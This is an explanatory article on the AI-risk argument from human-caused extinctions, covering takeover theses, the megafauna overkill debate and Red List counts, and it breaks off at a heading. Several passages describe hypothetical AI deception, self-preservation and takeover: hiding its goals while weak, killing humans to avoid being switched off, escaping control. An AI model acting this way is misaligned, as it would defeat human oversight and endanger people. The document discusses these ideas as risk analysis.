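# Human-caused species extinctions as a precedent for harm from indifferent, more capable AI

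## What is the argument from species extinctions to AI risk?

Humans have driven many other species extinct, mostly without wanting them gone. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite this as a precedent. They argue that if one capable species could destroy others while feeding and housing itself, AI systems more capable than humans might likewise destroy humanity without hating it. This argument, the extinction precedent, appears in popular books, magazine columns and technical papers, and the people who use it draw different conclusions from it.

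In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that humans' cognitive abilities let them outcompete other species for resources, which led to many extinctions, and that AI systems could likewise deprive humans of the resources they need to survive. He called this an argument by analogy, then gave a "less abstract" argument that AI could displace people economically and, by manipulating them, politically.

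Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Humans gained power over other species through abilities that those species lacked.
2. Humans used this power for their own ends, such as food, land and raw materials.
3. Many species died out as a side effect.
4. AI systems may come to stand to humans as humans stand to other species.
5. AI systems could therefore destroy humanity without being hostile to it.

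The evidence for premise 3 comes from two slightly overlapping periods. In the Late Quaternary extinctions, most of the world's largest land animals (megafauna, usually defined as animals above about 45 kg) died out roughly 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, with some later losses. How many of these losses humans caused is still disputed. The Holocene extinctions are those of the last 11,700 years, including those recorded since 1500.

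Premise 4 needs separate support, because the extinction of mammoths is not evidence about whether anyone will build an AI that outclasses humans, or about what such an AI would pursue. Proponents offer two further claims. The first, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. As an illustration, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that a self-driving car that becomes a better driver does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same things as means to those goals, such as staying in operation and controlling more resources. If both claims are true, a highly capable AI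 need not care about people, and it would have a reason to take the resources they live on, whatever its goal.

The conclusion is also limited to what "could" happen. One clear case of a species dying out as a side effect shows that extinction does not require hostility. It does not show that extinction is the usual result when a more capable species meets a less capable one, let alone the likely result with AI. Many people who cite the precedent shift from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

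### The main versions

One much-quoted statement of the idea does not mention animals. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), one of the earliest writers on the subject, wrote that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, able to rearrange matter on the scale of the solar system. It would do this to suit its goal, and living things would not survive unless it chose the new arrangement with them in mind. His argument is about death, and loss of control is part of it only as the stage before.

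Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, a list of statements and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) reproduced the list with his replies. One statement was that an AI need not specifically hate a person to hurt them, because leaving that person alive has an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the AI could have made from the same material. The example was an AI that maximises paperclips, a thought experiment that Bostrom had described in 2003. Caplan readily granted that AIs are not "automatically nice". The extinction record adds a real case to this reasoning, in which the survival of other species stood in the way of humans' use of resources and humans went ahead.

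Bostrom compares humanity's position under superintelligence to that of gorillas, which still exist, under humans. According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that surpass humans in general intelligence, humans owe their dominant position to brain capabilities that other animals lack, even those with stronger muscles or sharper claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, according to the same summary, and the fate of humans would come to depend in the same way on the machine. This is strictly a claim about control, because gorillas whose future depends on humans might have a good future or a bad one. The argument then extends to survival, since the publisher's description of the book adds that whether humanity survived at all would depend on the superintelligence's goals.

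Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem". In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length, he imagines asking gorillas what they think of having accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. He supposes that their verdict would be very negative, because their species has no future beyond what humans allow. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. This is again a question of control, and the label has kept that meaning. Campanella (2024) wrote that the gorilla problem "haunts the field of artificial intelligence", and described the danger as an intelligence that could marginalise humanity.

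Elsewhere, however, Russell also uses the animals to argue for the worse outcome. His 2019 magazine article, adapted from the same book, answers the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Even so, he points out, chimpanzees survive because humans let them, and humans have already wiped out other species. The reply clarifies premise 1 by showing that one species can have power over another without being superior at everything. An AI with obvious weaknesses could therefore still have power over humans, though the reply does not establish which advantages it would need.

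The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, argued that humans drove the West African black rhinoceros extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other plans for their habitats and horns, and that no one had to hate rhinos for this to happen. He expects that humanity would most likely die as a "banal side effect" of something a superintelligence was doing, and that people could no more foresee the details than the rhinos could. He gives, as a less likely example, an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to reduce corrosion. Neither piece of his animal evidence is strictly about the extinction of a species. The West African black rhinoceros was a subspecies, and other black rhinos survive. Tegmark also mentions "the other 83%" of wild mammals that humans have killed off, but that figure measures the decline in wild mammals,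 not the share of mammal species that have gone extinct.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) ties the precedent to competition. It warns that natural selection among AIs may favour selfish traits, and that AIs' advantages over humans could eventually lead to the displacement of humanity. Displacement here could mean loss of position or loss of life.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent treatment, compares AI systems to invasive species. It first considers whether humans and AIs could strike a bargain, as human groups do and as some species in effect do. Such bargains generally last, the paper argues, while both sides gain from them. A predator that needs its prey, for example, would harm itself by hunting it to extinction. But predator and prey occupy different ecological niches,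 whereas developers design AI systems to do what humans now do, so the paper prefers the comparison with invasive species. When an invader has large structural advantages, native species usually lose much of their former place or die out. The paper also cites the current mass extinction, which humans are causing unintentionally, and says that the same consequences are real possibilities for humans, who would face an immense imbalance of power without a mutually beneficial relationship.

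This last version is the most careful because it makes the threat of extinction depend on both a great imbalance of power and the stronger side not needing the weaker. The earlier versions mostly mention only the imbalance.

### Hostility, indifference and ignorance

All of these writers deny that an AI would have to be hostile to cause harm. They differ on what would cause the harm instead, and this affects what could prevent it.

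A hostile agent wants the other party dead, an indifferent agent gives the other party's survival little or no weight, and an ignorant agent does not know that the other party is at risk. A settler who shoots the last few birds of a species might be in any of these states, and the birds die in each case. But an ignorant settler who cares about birds will stop once someone explains that the species is at risk, while an indifferent one will keep shooting.

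*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policy makers, treats indifference as the central issue. Amnon Eden's examples are pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, and the sea mink, which went extinct because people hunted it, not because anyone "sought to exterminate" it. He adds that a superintelligence might hesitate no more over a city than people do over an anthill in the path of a motorway. The sea mink best fits the extinction precedent. Hunters meant to kill each mink but, on Eden's account, did not mean to end the species, so deliberate killing can cause an unintended extinction. The pigs show that a farmer can be indifferent to the welfare of animals and still take care to have plenty of them.

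Eden also claims that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior party may be. He offers little support beyond the examples, and people do protect some animals that are much less intelligent than pigs. He also stretches the word "indifferent" by applying it to a well-meaning AI that keeps everyone on hallucinogenic drugs because it does not understand what people value. That AI gives human welfare plenty of weight, and its mistake comes from ignorance of human values rather than of a danger to human survival.

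The difference between indifference and ignorance is also central to an exchange between Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks holds that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. This is a fair objection to stories in which a misunderstanding causes the disaster. Russell answers that the machine may well be aware of the problems, but if its goals leave out the things that people value, it will have no reason to count the harm as a harm. Greater intelligence might therefore help a machine understand the harm it causes, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, it would not make the machine care.

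The extinction precedent fits another scenario poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI that wants to keep running, expects that humans might switch it off, and concludes that eliminating them would remove the threat for good. They stress that such an AI would have no explicit malice "like a fictional villain", but it would still kill people deliberately, as a means to another goal. The closest animal parallel is a farmer who exterminates a predator to protect livestock. Unintended extinctions, such as that of a mammal whose forest people cleared, are evidence for a different mechanism.

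An AI could kill people as a side effect without being hostile or wanting to survive, so two objections to AI risk do not apply to such deaths. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. LeCun's objection, if correct, would count against the scenario in which an AI kills to avoid being switched off. Russell replies that self-preservation would arise anyway as a subgoal, since a machine that no longer runs can hardly achieve its objective.

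### Two framings of AI catastrophe

The precedent also figures in a disagreement about where an AI catastrophe would come from.

On the takeover framing, the disaster would come from AI systems gaining power over humans in pursuit of their own goals. Bengio and colleagues describe how this might happen. An AI's training gives it goals that conflict with human interests. It comes to value its own continuation, since that helps with almost any goal. While it is weaker than humans, it has reason to hide its aims and seem cooperative, and it may even keep to a mutually useful bargain. Once it is strong enough to do without people, it no longer has that reason to keep the bargain. On this view, the cause lies inside the AI system, in its goals and capabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, who divide catastrophic AI risks into four kinds, accordingly label the risk from "rogue AIs" as internal.

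On the structural framing, incentives and competition among many actors would cause the catastrophe, rather than any single actor. Hendrycks and colleagues use the label "environmental/structural" for what they call the AI race, in which competitive pressure could drive people to deploy AIs unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest". A company automates work because its rivals are doing so, or an army hands decisions to machines because its enemy's machines are faster, and each step makes sense to whoever takes it. Krueger suggests that many people might accept a 1 per cent risk that their system gets loose and kills everybody in exchange for a 99 per cent chance of enormous wealth and power. If enough people take that gamble, somebody's system will probably escape.

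Many writers hold parts of both views. In a July 2026 interview reported in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell uses the language of takeover, describing a "loss-of-control transition" after which AI systems achieve their objectives whether or not these match what people want. But he gives a structural explanation for why companies are approaching it. He says their chief executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. According to Russell, an executive who held back the next system until someone had solved the control problem would lose the company to its competitors and be out of a job. Bengio and colleagues also combine the two views, arguing that competition between laboratories and between countries selects for more autonomous AIs, which may end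 up outcompeting humans.

The animal extinctions fit both framings. They look structural at the level of individual people, because millions of people hunted, farmed and cleared land over many generations, most of them never met, and no authority among them decided which animals should die out. But the result also looks like a takeover by one species, since humans ended up controlling whether other species survived, as with Bostrom's gorillas. Humans gained this power over gorillas without a campaign to get it, so the animal record shows that one species can lose control of its fate to another that never set out to seize it.

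The comparison also leaves open whether humans correspond to AI systems as a group or to individual AI systems. If they correspond to a group with shared interests, or at least a shared indifference to people, the extinction record is a warning about takeover. If each AI system is more like an individual hunter, competing with other AI systems and taking what it can, the result is closer to the natural selection among AIs that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, which they discuss under the AI race rather than under rogue AIs.

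A third version of the analogy casts the companies and governments that build AI as the hunters. The problem with this version is that mammoth hunters endangered another species, while AI developers, if the warnings are right, endanger themselves along with everyone else. Gardels raises this when he asks whether any other species has wilfully put its own existence at risk. Russell answers with the example of a species of sloth that seems to have become addicted to a Valium-like substance in its food and lost interest in breeding. He uses it to show that a short-term reward can pull a species away from its long-term interest. Whether or not the sloth is a good model of an AI company, its decline does not require a more capable rival.

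## Did humans cause the extinction of the large Ice Age animals?

Humans probably caused most of the Late Quaternary extinctions, but researchers have argued about the cause for about two centuries and still do. The main proposed causes are the spread of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) from Africa and climate change during and after the last ice age. Many researchers think the two combined to cause the extinctions. Any explanation has to fit which animals died out, where they lived and when they disappeared.

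### Which animals disappeared, where and when

Large animals died out at a much higher rate than small ones. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed 1,000 kg or more, only 11 of which survived to the year 1000. The survivors are three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. Lowering the threshold to 100 kg and including meat-eaters gives 134 extinct species, 14 of which lived only on islands. Very few mammals of 1 to 9 kg died out, and almost no small vertebrates, insects or plants did. Some of the smaller species that were lost, such as certain dung beetles and scavenging birds, had depended on the large animals. Earlier extinctions in the past 66 million years were not concentrated among large animals in this way.

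Regions lost different shares of their large animals, and at different times. Svenning and colleagues give roughly this picture:

| Region | Losses | Main dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Moderate, including an elephant and a giant buffalo | Spread over a long period |
| Southern Asia | Moderate, including an elephant, a hippopotamus and a giant tapir | Between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago, varying by place |
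| Northern Eurasia | Heavier, including woolly mammoth, woolly rhinoceros and giant deer | Between 60,000 and 5,000 years ago, varying by place |
| North and South America | Severe, including all ground sloths, horses and relatives of elephants | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago |
| Australia | Almost total, with every land species of 50 kg or more | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago |
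| Islands | Often total or nearly so among the larger native animals | Sardinia about 7,500, Madagascar about 1,000, New Zealand about 600 years ago |

Africa's lighter losses may reflect the long time that its animals had to adapt to human hunters.

This pattern alone rules out some explanations. A comet impact, which a few researchers have proposed, would not explain why Australia's giants died out at least 20,000 years before those of the Americas. The disappearance of the mammoth steppe, the cold grassland of the far north, cannot explain most of the extinctions, because most of the 134 species lived in temperate or tropical climates.

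### The case for overkill

Naturalists first proposed in the late 18th and early 19th centuries that a species could go extinct. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (Stewart et al., 2025) traces the explanations that followed for the loss of the large Ice Age animals. Some writers blamed the Biblical flood or a sudden glaciation, others gradual climate change, and others overhunting, but nobody could date the bones well enough to settle the matter. Radiocarbon dating revived the debate in the mid-20th century. In 1966 and 1967, Paul Martin used the new dates to argue that people with specialised hunting weapons spread around the globe and quickly killed off many of the large species they met, an idea known as the overkill hypothesis.

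In the fastest version of the hypothesis, known as "blitzkrieg", small groups of people very rapidly wiped out North America's large animals. Svenning and colleagues reject this version, although they firmly hold that humans caused the extinctions. Large animals disappeared quickly from many individual places, but across whole continents they often coexisted with people for thousands of years, and kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. Svenning and colleagues argue for a slower process in which hunters killed animals faster than the herds could replace them, and losses increased as human populations grew and technology improved.

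Timing is central to their case. They report that in regions no earlier human relative had reached, well-dated extinctions always fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. The pattern is particularly clear on islands. In New Zealand, giant flightless birds called moas survived for thousands of years after the ice age ended, then died out soon after people came. The evidence is less clear in Australia. Stewart and colleagues note that some researchers there think certain species vanished well before the usual extinction dates and others lived alongside people for tens of thousands of years. Many Australian species have no direct dates.

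The large animals had also survived many earlier climate swings. Elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, until about 10,000 years ago. The northern ice sheets reached their greatest extent before the last ice age, and abrupt warmings and coolings like those of the last ice age go back at least 1.5 million years. Earlier swings wiped out woody plants in Europe and molluscs in the Atlantic, but they did not wipe out large mammals across the continents. If climate alone caused the extinctions, something must have been different about the last cycle, and Svenning and colleagues find no good candidate for that difference.

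More detailed evidence comes from lake mud, which holds the spores of fungi that grow on dung. Fewer spores mean fewer large plant-eaters nearby. In eastern North America the spores declined about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sharp cooling called the Younger Dryas, and in Australia they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady. But declines in south-eastern Brazil and at one site in the Peruvian Andes coincided with changes in climate. Tusks also hint that American mastodons, relatives of elephants, were not short of food before they disappeared. They matured at younger ages during their last 1,000 years, and animals that are short of food usually mature later.

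Sandom and colleagues tested the two explanations statistically in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014). For each country, they compared the severity of losses among mammals of 10 kg or more with how much the local climate had changed since the coldest part of the last ice age and how long humans and their relatives had been present. According to Svenning and colleagues, human history explained much of the variation and climate only a little. California, southern Australia and the South American pampas had fairly stable climates but lost most of their largest animals. The comparison has fewer independent cases than countries, because people reached all the countries of the Americas in one expansion. Islands that people settled separately, thousands of years later, make the general pattern more convincing.

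### Population histories from the genomes of survivors

*Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) looked at large mammal species that are still alive. Their populations should have grown if the extinctions had simply freed up food and space, but shrunk if the same pressure was acting on all large animals.

The team used one genome for each of 139 species. An animal carries two copies of most of its DNA, one from each parent, and each stretch of the two copies descends from a single ancestral copy. In an idealised population of N breeding animals, the two lines of descent have a 1/(2N) chance of meeting in any particular earlier generation, so on average they meet 2N generations back. The longer the two copies have been separate, the more mutations distinguish them, which lets researchers estimate when each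 stretch had its common ancestor. If, tracing back in time, an unusually large share of the lines that are still separate meet within one period, there were probably few breeding animals then. Repeating this along the whole genome gives a history of the "effective population size", which tracks the breeding population but is usually much smaller than a head count.

Of the 139 species, 126 show a clear downward trend over their whole histories, and larger species declined more steeply. The overall trend line shows numbers falling by about 3 per cent between one million and 50,000 years ago and by a further 89 per cent since then.

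Bergman and colleagues then asked whether climate could account for this. For each species, they fitted a model based on temperature and rainfall to the population sizes between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later sizes. The predictions were accurate until about 75,000 years ago. After that they were too high, and the error was largest for the last 25,000 years. The team also compared 32 models that used climate, human arrival or both. The best one used only human arrival and assumed that the decline that followed sped up and then levelled off.

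This evidence has several limitations. The team compared predictions over periods of 25,000 years, far too long to isolate an event such as the Younger Dryas, and used only average temperature and rainfall. When a population splits into separate groups, the traces in its DNA can look like a change in size. In the Americas the decline began before the known arrival of people, which could mean that people came earlier than archaeologists think or that the cooling before the coldest part of the ice age caused some of the decline. A model that includes a human arrival date will also tend to fit any late decline, whatever its cause. Still, human expansion explains the overall pattern more easily than climate does, because large mammals declined on every inhabited continent within a few tens of thousands of years, after similar climate swings over much longer periods had caused no comparable decline.

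### The case for climate, or for both

Researchers who favour climate as the explanation point to changes in the animals' habitat. As the ice age ended, forest replaced grassland in some regions, while others turned to wetland or suffered long droughts. Their case is best developed for the far north. In 2011 Lorenzen and colleagues combined ancient DNA, models of where each species could live and the human fossil record, and found that Arctic and sub-Arctic species each responded differently to climate and to people. Fordham and colleagues later modelled the woolly mammoth's range and estimated that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk greatly.

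Svenning and colleagues object that such models infer an animal's needs from the places where it lived while people were already hunting it. If mammoths survived longest in cold places because few hunters went there, a model could wrongly conclude that mammoths could live only in the cold. They also point out that muskoxen have done well since people reintroduced them to Eurasia. Neither point shows that climate was harmless, because a warmer climate can take away much of a species' range, as it did for many species that survived, and make it easier for hunters to wipe out the rest.

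Unlike a purely climatic explanation, this mixed explanation accounts for why the last cycle was worse than the earlier ones. Animals that had always recovered from a bad period now met human hunters before they could do so. Raia, Castiglione and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of how past warming affected life, and describe the human contribution to the collapse as synergistic. Svenning and colleagues reply that global statistical studies find little sign of such an interaction. But those studies use coarse data and could easily miss an interaction that lasted a few centuries in one region.

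Computer simulations have not settled the matter either. John Alroy's 2001 simulation of hunting in North America and others like it show that hunting can cause severe losses concentrated among large species. This counters the objection that human populations were too small to do so much damage, but it shows only that hunting could have been enough under the assumed conditions. More recent models that include climate often attribute the losses to climate and people together. Stewart and colleagues cite work by Pilowsky and colleagues (2023), in which people made existing climate stress worse, and by Fordham and colleagues (2024), in which people were the final cause of extinction for animals already in decline.

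Stewart and colleagues read 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024 and recorded the main cause each proposed. The main cause was humans in 82 papers (23 per cent), climate in another 82, and a mixture in 71 (20 per cent). About a third gave no main cause.

Views on the cause differ by academic discipline. In ecology journals, 36 per cent of papers attributed the extinctions mainly to humans and 17 per cent to climate, while in journals of Quaternary science, which studies the ice ages and the period since, the figures were 15 per cent for humans and 31 per cent for climate. Most archaeology papers (58 per cent) named no main cause. Views also differ by region. Almost all the island studies and most of the global ones attributed the extinctions to humans, whereas climate was the usual explanation for Eurasia and the Arctic. For Australia and the Americas, the three explanations had similar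 support, so Stewart and colleagues dispute the claim by Svenning's team that the evidence there has become lopsided.

Counting papers is a poor way to judge which side is right, because a paper from 1970 counts as much as one from 2024 and many papers concern a single region or species. The critics' objections to the evidence are more serious. Global studies depend on dates for fossils and for human arrival, but around a third of Australia's extinct megafauna species have no dates, and critics have found errors in the datasets. Random errors, though, would mostly weaken the match between human arrival and extinction rather than create one on several continents. The global evidence therefore still favours humans as the main cause. Confidence is highest for the islands, lower for the Americas and Australia, and lowest for the far north.

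### Hunters or scavengers?

If people hunted these animals to extinction, they should have left some butchered bones. Archaeologists have found kill sites of extinct species in Africa, Eurasia and both Americas, but none in Australia or New Guinea. Critics of the overkill hypothesis say there are too few. Defenders answer that most bones decay, that early hunters were sparse and that the number of known sites is about what they would expect. Stewart and colleagues observe that the two sides have never agreed on how many kill sites the hypothesis requires.

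In a July 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, Potter, Chatters and colleagues approached the question by studying what early Americans ate. According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere*, they examined data from 50 sites left by three cultures: the East Beringians of Alaska and the Yukon, the Clovis people of North America, and the makers of "fishtail" spear points in South America. They counted the animals at each site, multiplied each count by the food that species would yield, and compared the results with how common the animals would have been nearby. Giant plant-eaters such as mammoths and ground sloths provided 83 to 88 per cent of the food. Rabbits and mice provided very little, although they must have been far more common. The result held when the team inflated the counts of small animals.

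Other research on diet supports this. Archaeology Magazine's *What Happened to South America's Megafauna?* reports that Prates and colleagues found that megafauna made up more than 80 per cent of the bones at 15 South American sites. In *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet*, Chatters, Potter and colleagues (2024) analysed the bones of the Anzick child, an 18-month-old from Montana and the only known Clovis individual. The chemistry of an infant's bones partly reflects the mother's food, and this mother's diet most resembled that of a big cat that specialised in mammoths. The New York Times (2024) reported that the study suggested early Americans had hunted the giants "to oblivion", but one mother's diet is far too little evidence for that.

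Metin Eren and colleagues question whether people killed the animals they ate. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Archaeological Science: Reports*, they reviewed all 15 North American sites where Clovis tools were found with the remains of mammoths, mastodons or gomphotheres (another group of elephant relatives). *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (Archaeology Magazine, 2026) reports that they could not rule out scavenging. Eren also doubts that the Anzick child's mother ate a meat-heavy diet, because he thinks nobody could digest so much protein. He suggests that she had eaten maggots, which are high in the form of nitrogen that researchers take as a sign of such a diet. But Ben-Dor and Barkai argued in 2024 that people sought out very large animals for their fat, which would have reduced the need to live on protein.

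In Popular Archaeology's *Were Clovis foragers in Late Pleistocene North America big-game hunters*, Eren's co-author David Meltzer says that Clovis people probably did hunt mammoths, but that it would be odd if they alone among human groups had never scavenged. He argues that a stone tool beside a mammoth skeleton does not show how the mammoth died. Eren and other colleagues also question whether Clovis hunters had the atlatl, a stick for throwing darts with more force, according to Popular Archaeology's *Origin of atlatl hunting in North America* (2026). If they did not, they probably hunted mammoths differently than many reconstructions suggest, and perhaps at greater risk.

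Potter's evidence is about what people ate, while Eren disputes how they got it, so both could be right. The difference matters because scavenging does not reduce the number of living mammoths. But it would be surprising if people from Alaska to Argentina got more than four-fifths of their food from large animals they found already dead, especially as such animals were rare. If Potter's figures are sound, extensive hunting is the more likely explanation.

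Evidence of hunting is not enough to show that hunting caused the extinctions, so Potter also points to the dates. According to the university's account, the animals disappeared in the order in which people reached each region: mammoths and horses from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the large animals of Clovis-era North America by 12,800 years ago, and South America's gomphotheres and ground sloths about 11,600 years ago. Potter calls the case circumstantial and thinks that climate made the animals more vulnerable. Popular Archaeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths* (2026) describes the link to extinction as speculation by the team.

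The dates are open to challenge. Svenning and colleagues cite DNA from northern sediments as evidence that mammoths survived in parts of mainland North America for thousands of years after the last known bones. The Younger Dryas, a sudden cooling, also began about 12,900 years ago, so in much of North America the end of the megafauna coincided with it as well as with Clovis hunting. The earlier fall in dung spores suggests that the megafauna were declining before the cooling, but that fall also began before the Clovis period, so if hunters caused it, some must have arrived before then.

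Loukas Koungoulos and colleagues, writing in *npj Biodiversity*, described a bone fragment from a rock shelter on New Guinea's north coast, probably from one of the smaller giant kangaroos of the genus *Protemnodon*. The University of Western Australia's *Megafauna survived until 6,500 years ago on New Guinea coast* (2026) says that the animal may have survived there until about 6,500 years ago, more than 30,000 years after the giant kangaroos of Australia are thought to have disappeared. One fragment is weak evidence for such a late date, because older bones can end up in younger layers of a rock shelter. If the date is right, people did not wipe out large animals everywhere as soon as they arrived. Koungoulos and colleagues attribute the kangaroo's long survival to rugged country and a small human population, and suggest that it died out as its habitat shrank and the number of hunters grew.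 This mix of causes fits the slow version of overkill much better than the blitzkrieg version.

### Hunting rather than competition

Svenning and colleagues argue that people burning habitat or bringing in dogs and diseases would not explain why large animals died out in so many different places while small ones survived. Hunting could explain this pattern, because hunters had an obvious reason to prefer large animals, and these breed so slowly that even light hunting could shrink their numbers. Large-scale farming and land clearing came too late to cause most of the continental losses.

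Hunting is therefore the most likely way people caused the extinctions, though not the only one. Stewart and colleagues report growing interest in indirect human pressures, especially fire and the break-up of habitat. Burning may have contributed greatly to the extinctions in Australia, where there is no direct evidence of hunting. On Madagascar, researchers often link the losses to farming, forest clearance and the arrival of livestock.

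People who cite extinctions as a precedent for harm from AI tend to describe a process other than hunting. Krueger, for instance, wrote that humans outcompeted other species for resources. That may be true of many later extinctions, but mammoth hunters used the mammoths themselves as a resource rather than competing with them for grass. Yudkowsky's remark about an AI that could use people's atoms for something else is closer to what happened, since it also treats the victim's body as useful material. But a mammoth was an exceptionally good source of something hunters needed, and it is hard to see what human bodies would offer an AI that other matter would not. The hunting of the megafauna is therefore a weaker parallel for the usual AI scenario than the later cases in which people took over the land that animals lived on.

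In one respect, though, the Ice Age record makes the precedent more worrying. Bengio and colleagues treated a predator's need for its prey as a reason for restraint. If Potter's team is right about their diet, the first Americans relied on giant animals for most of their food and may still have helped to wipe them out. Prates and his colleagues think people in South America turned to smaller animals as a regular part of their diet only after the large ones had gone.

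## How have habitat loss and competition for resources removed species since then?

People kept hunting after the Ice Age, but since 1500 they have probably wiped out more species by taking over habitats and bringing in foreign animals and diseases. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which sorts species by their risk of extinction, is the main register of these losses. IUCN lists a species as Extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, and it leaves out species lost before 1500. *A Portrait of Extinction*, an analysis published with the redlist software package, reports that the list had 951 extinct species in mid-2026, of which 806 were animals and 145 were plants. Snails and slugs were the largest group, with 267 species, followed by birds with 164 and flowering plants with 138. The list also included 96 mammals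 and 96 fishes.

The dates on the list show when experts assessed a species, not when it died out. Almost half of the 951 received their current listing in 2020 or later, including 160 of the 164 birds, because of a systematic review. IUCN moved 310 species to Extinct in five years, but that number depends on which research projects happen to report, according to Catherine Numa of IUCN in El Periódico's *Un total de 44 especies animales, fúngicas y vegetales se extinguieron* (2026). The July 2026 update added 15 animals, most of which had disappeared decades earlier (Fräßdorf, 2026, *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*). One of them, the crested-tailed mulgara, a small Australian marsupial, was last collected alive in 1867.

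### Why the true number is higher

Red List assessors have examined only about 7 per cent of the species that scientists have described, according to *IUCN Red List*, a page from NECCA, Greece's environment agency. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues acknowledge in *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (2026) that assessors have covered birds and mammals well, but only a tiny fraction of fungi and arthropods, the group that includes insects. An insect species that lived only in a valley that has been cleared will usually be missing from the Red List, even if a museum has a specimen.

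Other species died out before anyone described them. The little bettong, a relative of the kangaroos, may have survived until about 1960, but scientists named it only in 2025, from old bones and mummified remains. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* notes that on some western Pacific islands, undetected extinctions of vulnerable birds may outnumber all the species known from fossils and living birds.

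Cooke, Sayol and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate these losses in *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves*. They used New Zealand as their standard because researchers there have studied bird bones so thoroughly that the list of lost species is probably close to complete. They then estimated how many extinct species an equally thorough search would find on other islands. Their total is about 1,300 to 1,500 bird species since the Late Pleistocene, or roughly one in nine, and they think that 55 per cent of these left no trace that anyone has found. The worst period came around 1300, after people reached the eastern Pacific. Most of these extinctions happened before 1500, so they do not belong in the Red List count, but they show how much a list of confirmed cases can miss. The estimate depends on the assumption that other islands resembled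 New Zealand.

Some species are also wrongly listed as extinct. A Californian fly that IUCN had listed as extinct was found again in 2023. Such rediscoveries are rare, and far too few to offset the extinctions among species that nobody has assessed.

### The dispute over a sixth mass extinction

Biologists disagree about whether these losses amount to a sixth mass extinction. In each of the five earlier ones, about three-quarters or more of all species disappeared within a geologically short time. John Wiens and Kristen Saban argue in *Questioning the sixth mass extinction* (2025) that recent losses fall far short of this. The Red List figures support them on the total so far, since the 951 extinct species are about 0.5 per cent of the 175,909 that IUCN has assessed. In *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), Saban and Wiens analysed 912 extinctions and found that extinction rates for plants,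 arthropods and land vertebrates have fallen since peaking about a century ago.

The term "sixth mass extinction" usually refers to the speed of the losses rather than the total. In *Accelerated modern human-induced species losses* (2015), Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues assumed that without people, about two in every 10,000 vertebrate species would die out per century. At that rate, the vertebrate extinctions of the last hundred years would have taken between 800 and 10,000 years, depending on the group. In *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* (2011), Anthony Barnosky and colleagues calculated that if every threatened species died out within a century and losses continued at that pace, mammals, birds and amphibians would each lose three-quarters of their species within about 240 to 540 years.

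Both sides could be right, because extinction can be much faster than normal and still be far from removing most species. But Barnosky's calculation is conditional, and conservationists save some threatened species. Delays in declaring species extinct also make recent decades seem to have had fewer extinctions than they did, which exaggerates the fall in rates that Saban and Wiens report. For example, observers last confirmed a slender-billed curlew, a migratory wading bird, in 1995, but IUCN declared it extinct only in 2025. Such delays are unlikely to account for the whole fall since the early 20th century.

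Robert Cowie and colleagues (2022) reached a far higher total by extrapolating from well-studied losses of land snails, estimating that 150,000 to 260,000 of the roughly two million known species may have gone extinct since 1500. Land snails are a risky basis for such an estimate because many species live on a single island or hillside and cannot move away from danger. The figure is not a reliable count, though it does show how little anyone knows about invertebrates.

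The extinction precedent does not need a mass extinction, so the causes of the confirmed losses matter more to it than their rate.

### What killed them

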